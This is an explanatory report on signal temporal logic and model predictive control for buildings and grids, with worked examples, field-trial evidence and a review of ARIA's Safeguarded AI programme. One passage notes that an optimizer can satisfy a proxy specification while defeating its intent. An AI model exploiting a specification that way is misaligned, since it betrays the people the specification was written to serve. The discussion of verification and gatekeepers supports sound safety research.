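# Temporal-logic control of buildings, microgrids and energy systems, compared with ordinary constrained optimization

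## How a timed requirement becomes a control problem

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on measured quantities over time, such as "whenever the room is occupied it is warm" or "frequency returns to its band within five seconds". Computer scientists developed it to check recordings and simulations of physical systems. Since 2014 engineers have also used it to generate controllers. A person writes the requirement as a formula, software translates the formula into constraints, and an optimizer looks for the cheapest control settings that meet them. Energy applications include heating and cooling, grid frequency, demand response (changing electricity use on request or in response to a price) and, in 2026, the power supply of data centres. Some AI safety researchers have proposed this domain as an early application of guaranteed-safe AI, in which a system's safety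 rests on a mathematical guarantee.

Engineers used optimizers to control buildings before anyone applied temporal logic to the task, and they wrote the requirements by hand as temperature limits and similar inequalities. To judge what the logic adds, we need to see how both approaches work, and a single room with a heater is enough to show this.

### Controlling a room by repeated planning

Model predictive control (MPC) works by making a plan, carrying out its first step and planning again. The controller needs a model of the room. Suppose that time runs in half-hour steps, that it is 5 degrees outside, that in each step the room loses a tenth of the difference between inside and outside, and that the heater at full power adds 3 degrees. (The numbers are invented for the example.) With $T_k$ for the temperature at step $k$ and $u_k$ for the heater's power, between 0 and 1, the model is

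$$T_{k+1} = T_k - 0.1\,(T_k - 5) + 3u_k.$$

At six in the morning the room is at 18 degrees, and from seven o'clock it must be at 20 or above. The controller measures the temperature and fetches a forecast of what it cannot influence, here the weather. It then solves an optimization problem to find the heater settings that use the least energy over a fixed number of future steps, called the horizon, subject to the model, the heater's limits and $T_k \ge 20$ for every step from the second onwards. The solution is 54% power for the first half hour, full power for the second, and half power after that, which holds the room at exactly 20. The controller applies only the first setting, 54%. At half past six it measures again, discards the rest of the plan and solves a new problem from the new temperature. Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2014) brought STL into this scheme in *Model Predictive Control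 with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. They concede that replanning does not ensure the best result over the long run, but say that it tends to do well in practice and makes the system more robust to disturbances and modelling errors.

Suppose someone opens a window, so that at half past six the room is at 18.1 degrees instead of the planned 18.3. Full power will bring it only to 19.79 by seven. No choice of settings meets the constraints, so the problem is infeasible and the solver returns no plan. Engineers guard against this by softening the bound to $T_k \ge 20 - s_k$, where the slack $s_k$ is zero or more, and adding a penalty on the slack to the energy cost. The softened problem always has a solution, which in this case (with a heavy enough penalty) is full power and a shortfall of 0.21 degrees. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive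 control for energy-efficient buildings*, tested a controller of this kind in an occupied home. They attribute temperature violations in operation to mismatch between model and building, wrong weather forecasts and equipment limits. Softening need not weaken the requirement. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* that if the penalty grows in proportion to the shortfall and its weight is above a threshold, the softened problem has the same solution as the strict one whenever the strict one has a solution.

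All of this is ordinary constrained MPC, without temporal logic. Its constraints can be much more complex than bounds. The heat pump that Liebeskind and colleagues simulate has a fan and a circulation pump that together draw 531 watts whenever the compressor runs, even at low power. They model this with a binary variable $b$ and the constraint $0.02\,b \le u \le b$. The compressor is off when $b$ is 0. When $b$ is 1, it can run anywhere between 2% and 100%, and the cost includes the 531 watts.

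A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an optimization problem with linear costs and constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Without the whole-number variables, it is a linear program (LP). Solvers can handle an LP in polynomial time, meaning that the effort grows only as a power of the problem's size, whereas the worst-case effort for a MILP grows exponentially with the number of whole-number variables. Good solvers often do far better than the worst case, but this is not guaranteed.

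### Writing the requirement as a formula

An STL formula starts from threshold conditions such as $T \ge 20$, which are true or false at each step. "And", "or" and "not" combine them in the usual way. Three further operators bring in time, each with an interval counted in steps from the present:

- "always within $[a,b]$" requires the formula that follows to hold at every step from $a$ to $b$ steps ahead;
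- "eventually within $[a,b]$" requires it to hold at one or more of those steps;
- "$\varphi$ until $\psi$ within $[a,b]$" requires $\psi$ to hold at some step in the interval and $\varphi$ to hold at every step up to that point.

Formulas can be nested. "Always within $[0,10]$, eventually within $[1,6]$, $T \ge 20$" means that from each of the steps 0 to 10, the room reaches 20 degrees somewhere between one and six steps later. Checking this requires sixteen steps of future temperature, because the deadline for step 10 is step 16. Sadraddini and Belta (2015) give the general rule in *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control*. A threshold condition needs no future values. "Always" and "eventually" add the upper end of their interval to whatever the inner formula needs, "and" and "or" need the longer of their two parts, and "until" adds its upper end to the longer of its two parts. An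 MPC controller has to plan at least as far ahead as the whole formula requires.

Deadlines also complicate replanning. If at six o'clock the requirement is to reach 20 degrees within three steps, the deadline must stay at half past seven each time the controller replans. A controller that restarted the count could postpone heating forever, even though each plan on its own met the requirement. Raman and colleagues and Sadraddini and Belta therefore include the recent past in the optimization problem as fixed values, so that earlier deadlines still apply. An engineer who writes a deadline by hand needs the same bookkeeping, but a plain temperature bound doesn't, because it applies to each step separately.

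### Robustness: how well a signal satisfies a formula

A signal either satisfies an STL formula or violates it, but STL also has a graded measure called robustness. Robustness is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if the signal violates it, and its size gives the margin. Conventions differ at exactly zero. For the condition $T \ge 20$, the robustness is $T - 20$. "Not" flips the sign. "And" takes the minimum of its parts, because the part with the lowest robustness limits the whole requirement, and "or" takes the maximum. Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, compare "always" to an "and" over all the steps and "eventually" to an "or", so "always" takes the minimum over its interval and "eventually" takes the maximum.

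Here is a five-step temperature trace, with its margins for two thresholds.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 18.6 | 19.4 | 20.3 | 20.8 | 19.7 |
| Margin for $T \ge 20$ | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Margin for $T \ge 18$ | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

"Always at 20 or above, steps 0 to 4" has robustness −1.4, the smallest entry in the first row of margins, so the trace violates it. "Eventually at 20 or above" over the same steps has robustness 0.8, the largest entry. A nested formula takes two passes. For "at some step from 0 to 2, the room is at 20 or above at that step and the next", the first pass takes the smaller margin in each pair of consecutive steps, which is −1.4 starting from step 0, −0.6 from step 1 and 0.3 from step 2. The second pass takes the largest of these, so the trace satisfies the formula by 0.3 degrees.

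"Until" combines the two operations. In "the room stays at 18 or above until it reaches 20", each step is a possible moment of arrival, and its score is the smaller of the margin for 20 at that step and the worst margin for 18 up to then. Step 2 scores 0.3. Step 3 has a margin of 0.8 for reaching 20, but it scores only 0.6 because the room started at 18.6. No other step scores higher, so the robustness is 0.6.

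A controller can use robustness in two ways. It can maximize robustness, alone or alongside the energy cost, to get a plan with some room for error. Or, if the problem is infeasible, it can accept a robustness slightly below zero, much as ordinary MPC uses slack. However, robustness is a crude measure of comfort because it depends only on the worst moment. A room that stayed at 18.6 degrees for all five steps would score −1.4 on the "always" formula, the same as the trace in the table. Shi and Jones measure violations in Kelvin-hours, the depth of the shortfall multiplied by its duration. By that measure, the trace scores 1.15 and the room at 18.6 degrees scores 3.5.

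### From the formula to 0/1 variables

Return to the room at 18 degrees, with the requirement that it reaches 20 at some step within the next three. The first move is to write the time operator out step by step, as Bahari Kordabad, Mamduhi and Soudjani (2026), in *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants*, do for a formula of just this shape: $T_1 \ge 20$ or $T_2 \ge 20$ or $T_3 \ge 20$. The trouble is the "or". An optimizer works with a list of constraints that must all hold together, and here only one of the three has to. The standard remedy is to give each alternative a switch $z_k$ that must be 0 or 1:

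$$T_k \ge 20 - 10\,(1 - z_k) \quad \text{for } k = 1, 2, 3, \qquad z_1 + z_2 + z_3 \ge 1.$$

With $z_k = 1$ the inequality becomes $T_k \ge 20$. With $z_k = 0$ it becomes $T_k \ge 10$, which has no effect because this room stays above 14 degrees for the next three steps even with the heater off. The last inequality requires at least one $z_k$ to be 1. The 10 is called a "big M", a number large enough to disable a constraint.

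The room cannot reach 20 by step 1, because full power warms it only to 19.7. Reaching 20 at step 2 takes heat equal to 1.54 steps at full power, and reaching it at step 3 takes 1.93, because the room has longer to lose the heat it gains. The solver therefore sets $z_2$ to 1. An engineer who had simplified the requirement to a single bound, $T_3 \ge 20$, would have used about 25% more heat. But the engineer could also write the same four inequalities by hand, and most of the comparison between temporal logic and ordinary MPC depends on this fact.

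"Always" needs no switches. The requirement "at 20 or above at each of the next three steps" becomes three inequalities that must all hold, $T_1 \ge 20$, $T_2 \ge 20$ and $T_3 \ge 20$, and the optimizer can use them directly as constraints.

The difference has a geometric reason. The cheapest plan that reaches 20 at step 2 gives temperatures of 18.3, 20 and 18.5. The cheapest plan that reaches 20 at step 3 gives 16.7, 18.3 and 20. Both satisfy the "eventually" requirement, but averaging their heater settings also averages their temperatures, giving about 17.5, 19.2 and 19.25, so the room never reaches 20. A set of plans is convex if every weighted average of two plans in the set is also in the set, and efficient methods such as linear programming depend on that property. An "eventually" requirement can break convexity, but an "always" requirement cannot, because the average of two temperatures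 that are both at least 20 is also at least 20.

The first translation in use created more 0/1 variables than necessary. Raman and colleagues gave every threshold condition its own 0/1 variable at every step, constrained to be 1 exactly when the condition is true. This handles any formula over linear conditions, but it adds 0/1 variables even for "always", which doesn't need them. Kurtz and Lin (2022), in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*, showed that only "or", "eventually" and "until" require 0/1 variables. They also showed that $n$ alternatives need only $\log_2(n+1)$ of them, rounded up, so the room's three alternatives need two. On a robot-navigation problem with a 50-step horizon, their encoding cut the 0/1 variables from 2,616 to 166 and the solution time from 749 seconds to 13, but on short horizons the older kind of encoding was often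 faster.

Bahari Kordabad and colleagues take the switches out of the optimization. They list the sets of inequalities that would each be enough to satisfy the formula, rank them by how promising they look, and solve one problem without whole-number variables for each set in turn until one succeeds. For the requirement "at both step 0 and step 1, the room is at 20 at that step or within the two after it", choosing one step to meet each obligation gives nine combinations. Removing the redundant ones leaves three: the room is at 20 at step 1, at step 2, or at both step 0 and step 3. The method is meant for systems with nonlinear dynamics, but any STL formula over a finite horizon can be broken down in the same way into a list of ordinary constrained control problems, of which the controller has to solve one.

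Smith and Leahy still describe MILP as the state of the art among methods that never return a wrong plan and always find a right one if it exists, but they say it performs poorly on long horizons. On random multi-robot tasks, their alternative, which uses a logic solver, took 50% to 96% less time than the open-source MILP solver SCIP but more time than the commercial solver Gurobi.

### Formulas that need no whole numbers

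The observation about "always" has a general form. Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2017), in *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, a longer manuscript by the same group, single out the formulas built only from linear threshold conditions (or their negations), "and", and "always". They prove that if the control problem is convex without such a formula, it remains convex with it. The proof is short. Each linear condition at one step confines the plan to one side of a flat boundary, which is a convex set. "And" takes the overlap of such sets, and the overlap of convex sets is convex. "Always" is "and" repeated over the steps. If the dynamics and the cost are linear as well, the whole problem is an LP, solvable in polynomial time with no integer variables. (With a quadratic cost it would be a quadratic program, still convex and still manageable.)

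The theorem is good news for computation, but it also limits what anyone can claim for the logic. A compact translation of a formula of this kind produces the same inequalities that a building engineer would write anyway, so the optimum is the same either way. The notation itself therefore cannot save energy or improve comfort. Its remaining advantage is convenience. In their 2014 paper, Raman and colleagues call the manual conversion of requirements into constraints "cumbersome and problem-specific" and present automatic conversion as a key contribution. That argument is reasonable for a page of interlocking deadlines but weak for a temperature limit. Some formulas outside the fragment also reduce to bounds. For example, an occupancy rule contains an implicit "or" (the room is empty or it is warm), but a schedule known in advance determines the steps at which the limit applies.

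Raman and colleagues also point out in the 2017 manuscript that once a controller works in discrete steps, STL is formally equivalent to linear temporal logic, an older and simpler language whose formulas deal only with true-or-false statements and the order of steps. They give two reasons for keeping STL. First, its formulas use real time, so "within 90 minutes" stays the same if the engineer moves from half-hour to quarter-hour steps, whereas a step count would have to change from three to six. Second, STL's robustness measure has no natural counterpart in the older logic. The first reason concerns readability, while the second could affect how a controller behaves, provided the controller uses robustness for something that a slack variable or a tightened bound would not have done equally well.

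### Five questions for each case

These distinctions lead to a test for any published use of STL in an energy system.

1. Does the formula need more than bounds? If writing it out gives only linear inequalities that hold together, the logic has contributed notation. If it leaves real alternatives, such as a choice of when to meet a deadline, the controller needs 0/1 variables or something equivalent, and automatic translation may have saved work and mistakes.

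2. Is there a like-for-like baseline? This is a comparison controller with the same model, forecast, cost and requirements, whose author did not write the requirements in temporal logic. A comparison with a thermostat measures the value of planning ahead, which ordinary MPC also provides. Even between two optimizing controllers the details matter. Liebeskind and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons of MPC with reinforcement learning (control learned by trial and error) fixed one way of expressing comfort for each method, and so mixed the effect of the method with the effect of the formulation. When they separated the two on one simulated house, the algorithms differed by at most 2% in energy use at the largest comfort weight they compared, while the choice between strict and softened comfort bounds changed it by 7% to 33%. An STL controller with strict bounds that faces a rival with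 soft ones could show a gap of that size with the logic contributing nothing.

3. Did the researchers try it on a model or on equipment? A simulation that runs on the controller's own equations has no mismatch between model and building, which is one of the main causes of violations in practice. A detailed independent simulator is a harder test, and an occupied building harder still.

4. What did it cost to compute? Time is plentiful in a building, where Liebeskind and colleagues replan every fifteen minutes and allow the solver two seconds, and much scarcer in frequency control. Preparing the problem counts as well as solving it, since in most of the small tests by Raman and colleagues the translation took longer than the solution.

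5. What does the guarantee assume? The proof in the 2017 manuscript covers a controller that measures the full state of the system, has an exact prediction of every disturbance over the horizon, and finds a solution each time it replans. Sadraddini and Belta drop the exact prediction and ask only for known limits on the disturbance, at the price of more cautious plans, but they are explicit that their theorem does not promise that a solution will exist. They also warn that a formula satisfied at the sampled steps may fail in between, so a room that is at 20 degrees on every half hour may still have dipped below it at a quarter past. And the window that someone opened after six o'clock was in nobody's forecast.

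## Why energy systems were proposed for guaranteed-safe AI

Control engineers have long proved properties of their controllers. In May 2024 a group of AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed that developers of powerful AI systems should do something similar. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that tests alone cannot establish that such a system is safe, because testers may miss the inputs on which it fails. It proposes a quantitative guarantee built from three parts instead. The last two columns of the table are illustrations, since the paper's own examples include self-driving cars, household robots and the management of computing centres.

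| Part | What it is | For a heated building | For a power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings | Equations for heat gain and loss, with ranges for weather and occupancy | Equations for power flow and frequency, with a list of possible faults |
| Safety specification | A mathematical description of which effects are acceptable | The comfort band and the hours when it applies | Limits on voltage, frequency and the loading of lines |
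| Verifier | A procedure that shows, by a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the model | A check that the heating plan keeps to the band for all weather and occupancy in the ranges | A check that the controller keeps the grid within its limits after each fault on the list |

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide. Hand-built engineering models of well-understood environments rank near the top for world models, and a proof relative to the model ranks near the top for verifiers. A hand-written specification of a narrow property, such as a comfort band, reaches only level 3 on a scale from 0 to 7. They note that writing such specifications is already routine in controller design. That makes a building or a grid look like an easy place to start.

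The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. According to the paper, if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a controller that provably meets its specification over $n$ steps in the model meets it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For a building model with half-hour steps and a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each, this lower bound is 95% for a day, 71% for a week and 24% for thirty days. The actual probability may be higher, because a wrong model doesn't always produce a cold room. But a guarantee meant to last a heating season needs a far more reliable model.

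### ARIA's programme and its energy projects

Dalrymple was then directing Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public research funder. Its central idea was a "gatekeeper". Advanced AI models would help engineers write the world model and the specification, and would also search for proofs and train a controller for one job. A separate, much simpler program would check the proof before the controller went into service. Dalrymple (2024) suggested in *Safeguarded AI* that balancing electricity grids was a possible early demonstration, along with supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks.

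The programme's call for applications projects, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), named five energy uses:

- dispatching power in real time to match supply and demand;
- monitoring and stabilising the grid's phase;
- forecasting demand;
- keeping network models up to date, for instance when households install solar panels;
- planning new transmission capacity.

The list was provisional and did not include heating and cooling buildings. ARIA hoped that by 2028 an operator in at least one field would be using a safeguarded system in daily work. It wanted fields where full adoption would be worth billions of pounds.

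The evidence that energy would be a valuable application was the cost of balancing supply and demand. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) puts this cost for Britain's grid at £7 billion over 2022/23, while Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, puts it at over £3 billion a year. Whichever figure is right, it is the total cost, and neither source estimates how much of it a safeguarded AI system would save.

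One ARIA-funded team, SAGEflex at the University of Oxford, wants to coordinate electric vehicles, batteries and heat pumps in buildings so that they adjust their demand to suit the grid. According to the project description, *SAGEflex*, central dispatch is infeasible for millions of small devices because it needs too much computation and communication. The team instead proposes multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn to act together. The university says that grid operators and the companies that pool flexible devices have not adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees.

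PSAL Oxford's own page, *ARIA SAGEflex*, lists two outputs from 2026. The first, GradMAP, is a learning method that coordinates large populations of devices while accounting for network limits and uncertainty. The second uses reinforcement learning to cap processor power in an AI data centre so that the data centre can help stabilise grid frequency. The page's summaries mention no proof certificate, temporal-logic specification or field trial. As of October 2026, none of the ARIA-funded energy projects appears to have reported a result from a working grid or an occupied building.

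ARIA has changed direction. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped selecting a team to develop the machine-learning part because general-purpose AI models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought many of the capabilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. His leading candidate for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall. Power grids still came up, but as equipment to protect from hackers.

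The agency then dropped the planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems. According to the programme's current page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, first-round projects will run to their scheduled end and a few may get extensions. The latest round consists of eight cybersecurity projects. Nora Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director, and her revised plan of May 2026 (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*) moves the £18 million meant for machine learning to tools for modelling and verification. She still lists energy as a domain for later but leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027. The programme closes at the end of that year.

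ARIA attributes its change of plan to the pace of AI progress and the failure of its assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper now looks less likely. None of these reasons concerns energy, so the change is not evidence against the idea for grids. However, the follow-on projects that could have tested the idea there have lost their route to funding.

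### The case for energy and the objections to it

ARIA's call set conditions for an early application, and Dalrymple's 2025 article argues for grids specifically. Together, they rely on four claims about energy systems.

**The physics is well understood.** ARIA wanted problems that are hard because they have many components, not because the science is unsolved. Heat flow and electric power fit that description, but the behavior of people in a building does not, and weather forecasts are always partly wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include everything a person might do, without predicting what they will do, and the verifier can check every case.

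The reply is sound, but it can make a guarantee harder to obtain. Suppose the room from the first section is at 20 degrees, the outside temperature is 5, and an open window raises the heat loss per half hour from a tenth of the temperature difference to three tenths. The room then loses 4.5 degrees every half hour, and the heater can supply only 3. If the model allows the window to be open at any time, no controller can guarantee 20 degrees. To get a guarantee, the engineer has to leave the window out of the model, weaken the specification, or assume a limit on how long people keep windows open, and each of these makes the guarantee cover less.

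**The limits are already written down.** Grid codes set limits on voltage and frequency, and leases and service contracts often set a comfort band. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda, gives an invented example set in an office building on a summer afternoon. The grid requests a reduction of 120 kilowatts between 14:00 and 16:00, and the building has 60 seconds to commit. The agreed band is 21 to 26 degrees, which the tenants' software agent may relax by up to one degree for events that earn compensation. A verifier checks the operator's plan against the worst case within the declared margin of error. The operator's agent then revises the plan to pre-cool the building from 13:30, let temperatures rise by two degrees and deliver a reduction of 120 kilowatts instead of 150.

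The limit in this example is negotiable, so somebody has to decide who may change it and at what price. A written limit may also be a poor summary of what people want. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can match people's wishes in normal conditions but stop matching them once an optimizer targets it. For example, an optimizer whose objective includes the cost of cooling would tend to hold the office at 26 degrees all afternoon, which satisfies the contract but may leave everyone there dissatisfied.

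**Operators can measure the outcome.** Meters continuously record temperature, power and frequency, and existing controllers provide a baseline, which ARIA's call also required. This makes energy a good field for measuring savings. The rates of rare disasters are much harder to measure. Dalrymple points to nuclear power, where safety systems often have to show a chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 per year. Establishing such a rate with 95% confidence by observation alone would take about 30,000 failure-free years of operation, totalled across installations. That is a reason to want a proof, but it also means that measurements can do little to confirm the proof's assumptions about rare events. Cold rooms in buildings are common enough to count, so a field trial can check a guarantee about them, but much less is at stake.

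**Savings are worth a lot of money.** Dalrymple says that operators keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready because they lack a detailed picture of how close the grid is to a blackout. With a provable bound on the risk, they could hold less in reserve and waste less renewable energy. This is plausible, but requiring such a bound could also increase the reserve they need. Under the 2024 framework, the world model should overestimate possible harms where feasible, and a controller that must handle every case in such a model may need more reserve than operators keep today.

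The other difficulty is that operators already plan with optimization, and its results can come with certificates. Solving a linear program also produces a second set of numbers, the dual solution, which a short program can use to confirm that no cheaper plan exists. Dalrymple's own list of useful certificates includes those from branch and bound, the standard method for solving a MILP. Ordinary predictive control also saves energy in real buildings without ARIA's tools. For problems that existing solvers can handle, a safeguarded AI system would therefore have to beat a method that is cheap, familiar and already checkable. The case for such a system looks stronger for the problem that SAGEflex chose, if central dispatch does fail at that size.

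### Separating the AI from the temporal logic

The proposal is that AI should help build and run the controller, and that people should write the requirements in a temporal logic. Either idea could succeed or fail without the other.

AI could estimate a building's heat loss from meter data, turn the wording of a lease into a formula, or propose a plan for the verifier to check. Early results from grid engineering suggest that AI does best when a solver handles the arithmetic. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (2026) describes AI agents that look up regulations and run established solvers, while engineers make the decisions. The network reinforcements that the agents designed with an optimizer in the loop cost 33% to 67% less on average than those they designed alone. *Grid-Agent* (2025) also pairs language models with numerical optimization,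 to correct violations of network limits, and reports good results on standard test networks rather than a live grid. Neither result depends on temporal logic, and an AI model can also write ordinary constraints.

The framework doesn't require temporal logic either. Dalrymple and colleagues mention probabilistic temporal logics as one way to write a specification, and inequalities on the probability of reaching certain states as another. They point out that temporal logic can express properties that reward functions, the usual way to state goals in reinforcement learning, typically cannot. This argument is much weaker for ordinary constrained MPC, which states its requirements as constraints rather than rewards.

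Dalrymple's grid examples don't need temporal logic either. They include never letting voltage fall below a set level and always keeping a certain number of minutes of backup power. Each is an "always" formula with a single threshold, which amounts to an ordinary bound.

Ammann's plan describes specifications as "probabilistic temporal-logic claims", for example an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome. This language is richer than the STL of the first section, which has no probabilities, so an STL controller that works well in a building would support only part of what the programme proposes.

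The best argument for a formal language in this setting is that people may find its requirements easier to check. Ammann expects that if AI systems write the models, constraints and proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which humans must then read carefully. An engineer may well find a mistake faster in a two-line formula than in the several hundred inequalities that a program generates from it. The benefit probably depends on how complex the requirements are, as it does when writing them. An experiment could settle this by giving engineers faulty requirements in both forms and counting the errors they catch.

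## What ordinary predictive control achieves in real buildings and microgrids

Ordinary constrained MPC is an alternative to an STL controller, and researchers have been testing it in real buildings since 2005. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers covering 206 tests, mostly of MPC but some of reinforcement learning. In the tests whose methods they considered reliable, the controllers cut energy bills by an average of 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. An STL controller that saves about this much compared with a thermostat is therefore only matching the savings from ordinary MPC.

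### What goes into the optimization problem

An office trial in California shows the kind of model and data that predictive control needs. Blum, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Field demonstration and implementation analysis of model predictive control*, controlled the heating, cooling and ventilation of two office floors, about 6,000 square metres, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They divided the floors into four groups of rooms, one for each rooftop air unit, and modelled each group as two stores of heat (the interior and the walls) joined by thermal resistances. Software refitted the model daily to recent measurements, and a weather service supplied a 24-hour forecast. To predict the heat from people and equipment, the controller averaged the electricity use at the same hour and weekday over the previous 90 days.

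Every ten minutes the controller solved a new problem with a 24-hour horizon. Without the details of the air supply, a problem of this kind is to minimize

$$\sum_k \left(p_k E_k + w\,s_k^2\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_k - s_k \le T_k \le U_k + s_k, \quad s_k \ge 0,$$

together with the building model and the limits of the equipment. Here $E_k$ is the energy used in step $k$, $p_k$ is its price, $L_k$ and $U_k$ are the ends of the comfort band, $s_k$ is the slack and $w$ is the weight of the penalty. The band can change from step to step, so an office can have a narrow one in working hours and a wide one at night. The Berkeley team minimized energy, which amounts to a constant price. They kept the band at 22.2 to 23.2 degrees around the clock because the old controls had almost no schedule either.

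Blum and colleagues softened the comfort band so that the problem would always have a solution, and they describe this as typical for room temperature. They kept other limits strict, such as a minimum air flow that stops the cooling coil from freezing. Khabbazi and colleagues also found that researchers across the field often softened temperature limits to avoid infeasible problems, but usually enforced equipment limits strictly.

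The Berkeley team squared the slack in the penalty. Unlike the proportional penalty in the first section, a squared penalty generally does not reproduce the strict solution. A tiny violation adds almost nothing to the objective because its square is close to zero, so the optimal plan may sit slightly outside the band even when it could stay inside.

A price that changes during the day lets the controller save money without saving energy. For example, the room from the first section might start at 20 degrees and have to stay at or above that for four half-hour steps. A half hour at full power costs 10 pence in the first two steps and 30 pence in the last two. Holding the room at exactly 20 degrees takes half power throughout and costs 40 pence. The cheapest plan runs the heater at full power for the first two steps, which warms the room to 22.9 degrees, then turns it off for the third and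 runs it at 18% power in the fourth. This costs 25.4 pence, or 36% less, although it uses 9% more energy because a warmer room loses heat faster. The controller needs no instruction to preheat because the prices, the model and the lower limit already make preheating the cheapest plan.

Problems like this take little computation to solve. *Model predictive control lowers barriers to adoption of heat-pump water heaters* (2025), a field study, used five-minute steps over one day, which gave 1,174 variables and about 1,440 constraints. The researchers could convert the problem to a linear program, which a desktop-class processor solved in about 0.06 seconds. They think a cheap microcontroller could probably solve it too.

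### Four field trials

At Berkeley, the team alternated between MPC and the old controls roughly every week from October to December 2020, running MPC for 31 days and the old controls for 27. The team reports that MPC used about 40% less energy for heating, cooling and ventilation. Temperatures were similar overall, but in the area served by one rooftop unit, the afternoon extremes were about 1 degree warmer and half a degree colder under MPC.

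Much of the 40% may be due to the old controls, which held the supply air at a fixed 20 degrees and a fixed pressure and generally never switched the rooftop units off. On a warm day they moved about 80% of the design air flow all day, whereas MPC cooled the air further in the early morning and moved half the design flow. Fan power in the team's model grows with the cube of the air flow, so this change alone cuts it by about three quarters. The pandemic had also left the offices unusually empty. A simple rule that slowed the fans on mild days or in empty offices might have captured part of the saving without any optimization.

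For safety, the team relied on simple checks rather than the kind of proof that guaranteed-safe AI requires. The building's own control system checked each setting from the optimizer against allowed ranges and rates of change. If no signal arrived for 20 minutes, the old controls took over. An operator could also switch MPC off at any time.

In a better comparison, Czech researchers ran MPC in one block of a large university building while an almost identical block kept its existing controls, which adjusted the heating to the weather (Ferkl, Široký and Prívara, 2010, *Model Predictive Control of Buildings*). Široký, Oldewurtel, Prívara and colleagues (2011) describe a two-month experiment in a Prague building, where the controller set the temperature of the water supplied to heated ceilings and penalized discomfort in its objective. Blum and colleagues, who reviewed earlier trials, report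 an energy saving of 15% to 28% for the Prague experiment, depending on insulation and outdoor temperature.

The Swiss OptiControl project ran MPC for seven months in a fully occupied office building. *Model Predictive Climate Control of a Swiss Office Building* (Sturzenegger and colleagues, 2016) reports reliable operation and good comfort. Blum and colleagues list the saving as 17%, but the Swiss team had to simulate the old controls, so this figure compares the real building under MPC with a simulation.

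The fourth trial ran for 59 days in early 2023 in an occupied all-electric house in a cold climate. Pergantis and colleagues (2024), in *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house*, used MPC on 33 of those days and spent 15 commissioning and debugging it. On the other 11 days, the heat pump ran on its factory controls at temperatures the occupants chose. The team used those days as the baseline and supplemented them with records from earlier years. In one comparison, the heating equipment used 13% less energy on a cold day with MPC than on a warmer day without it.

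### Why many reported savings are too high

According to Khabbazi and colleagues, 71% of the papers used methods that may make their savings estimates unreliable. They examined three choices in trial design. The table gives average energy savings for each choice, with longer tests counting for more. Each row leaves out most of the tests marked as unreliable in the rows above.

| Design of the trial | Homes | Commercial buildings |
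|---|---|---|
| Measured baseline | 23% | 17% |
| Simulated baseline | 34% | 23% |
| Whole building controlled | 23% | 13% |
| Part of the building controlled | 25% | 27% |
| Seven days or longer | 22% | 15% |
| Shorter than seven days | 57% | 41% |

Simulated baselines are risky because building models are often wrong by 10% to 20%, which is about as large as the savings they are used to measure. Researchers also tune these models by hand. Khabbazi and colleagues suspect that some researchers unintentionally make the old controls look worse than they were.

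Using MPC in only part of a building can increase energy use in the rest. If MPC lets one floor cool down at night, heat flows in from the neighbouring floors, whose heaters then work harder. A researcher who meters only the controlled floor will count that heat as a saving. The review reports a significance test for only one of the three differences, the one between whole and partial control in commercial buildings, and it was significant (p = 0.004).

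Short tests can similarly overstate the saving. An MPC controller may start with walls that the old controls had warmed and let them cool during the test, so the old controls have to reheat them afterwards. This could account for most of the apparent saving over a few days, but it hardly matters over a month. The table has only four short tests in each of its two groups, however, so the evidence on them is thin.

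There are also few reliable results. The 13% average saving on commercial energy bills comes from six tests, and the 16% average for homes comes from twelve. Only 9% of the papers gave confidence intervals for their savings.

Khabbazi and colleagues screened the tests for how researchers measured the baseline, but not for how good the baseline controls were. The Berkeley trial passed this screening as one of several that covered most of a large building, but its 40% saving is relative to controls that ran the fans hard all day. The saving may be much smaller where the existing controls are better. One of the lowest results in the review by Blum and colleagues comes from a team that tested a commercial MPC product in an office, a courthouse, a hospital and a high school for 7 to 15 months and found savings of between 0% and 9%.

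Electricity prices can affect savings as much as the baseline does. *Commercial building HVAC demand flexibility with model predictive control* (2025) reports potential savings of up to 61% of annual energy costs compared with existing rule-based controls. That figure depends on the variable prices in the study, and a building on a flat tariff could not achieve it by shifting its energy use. Khabbazi and colleagues also expected larger savings under complicated tariffs, but had too few reliable tests to check this.

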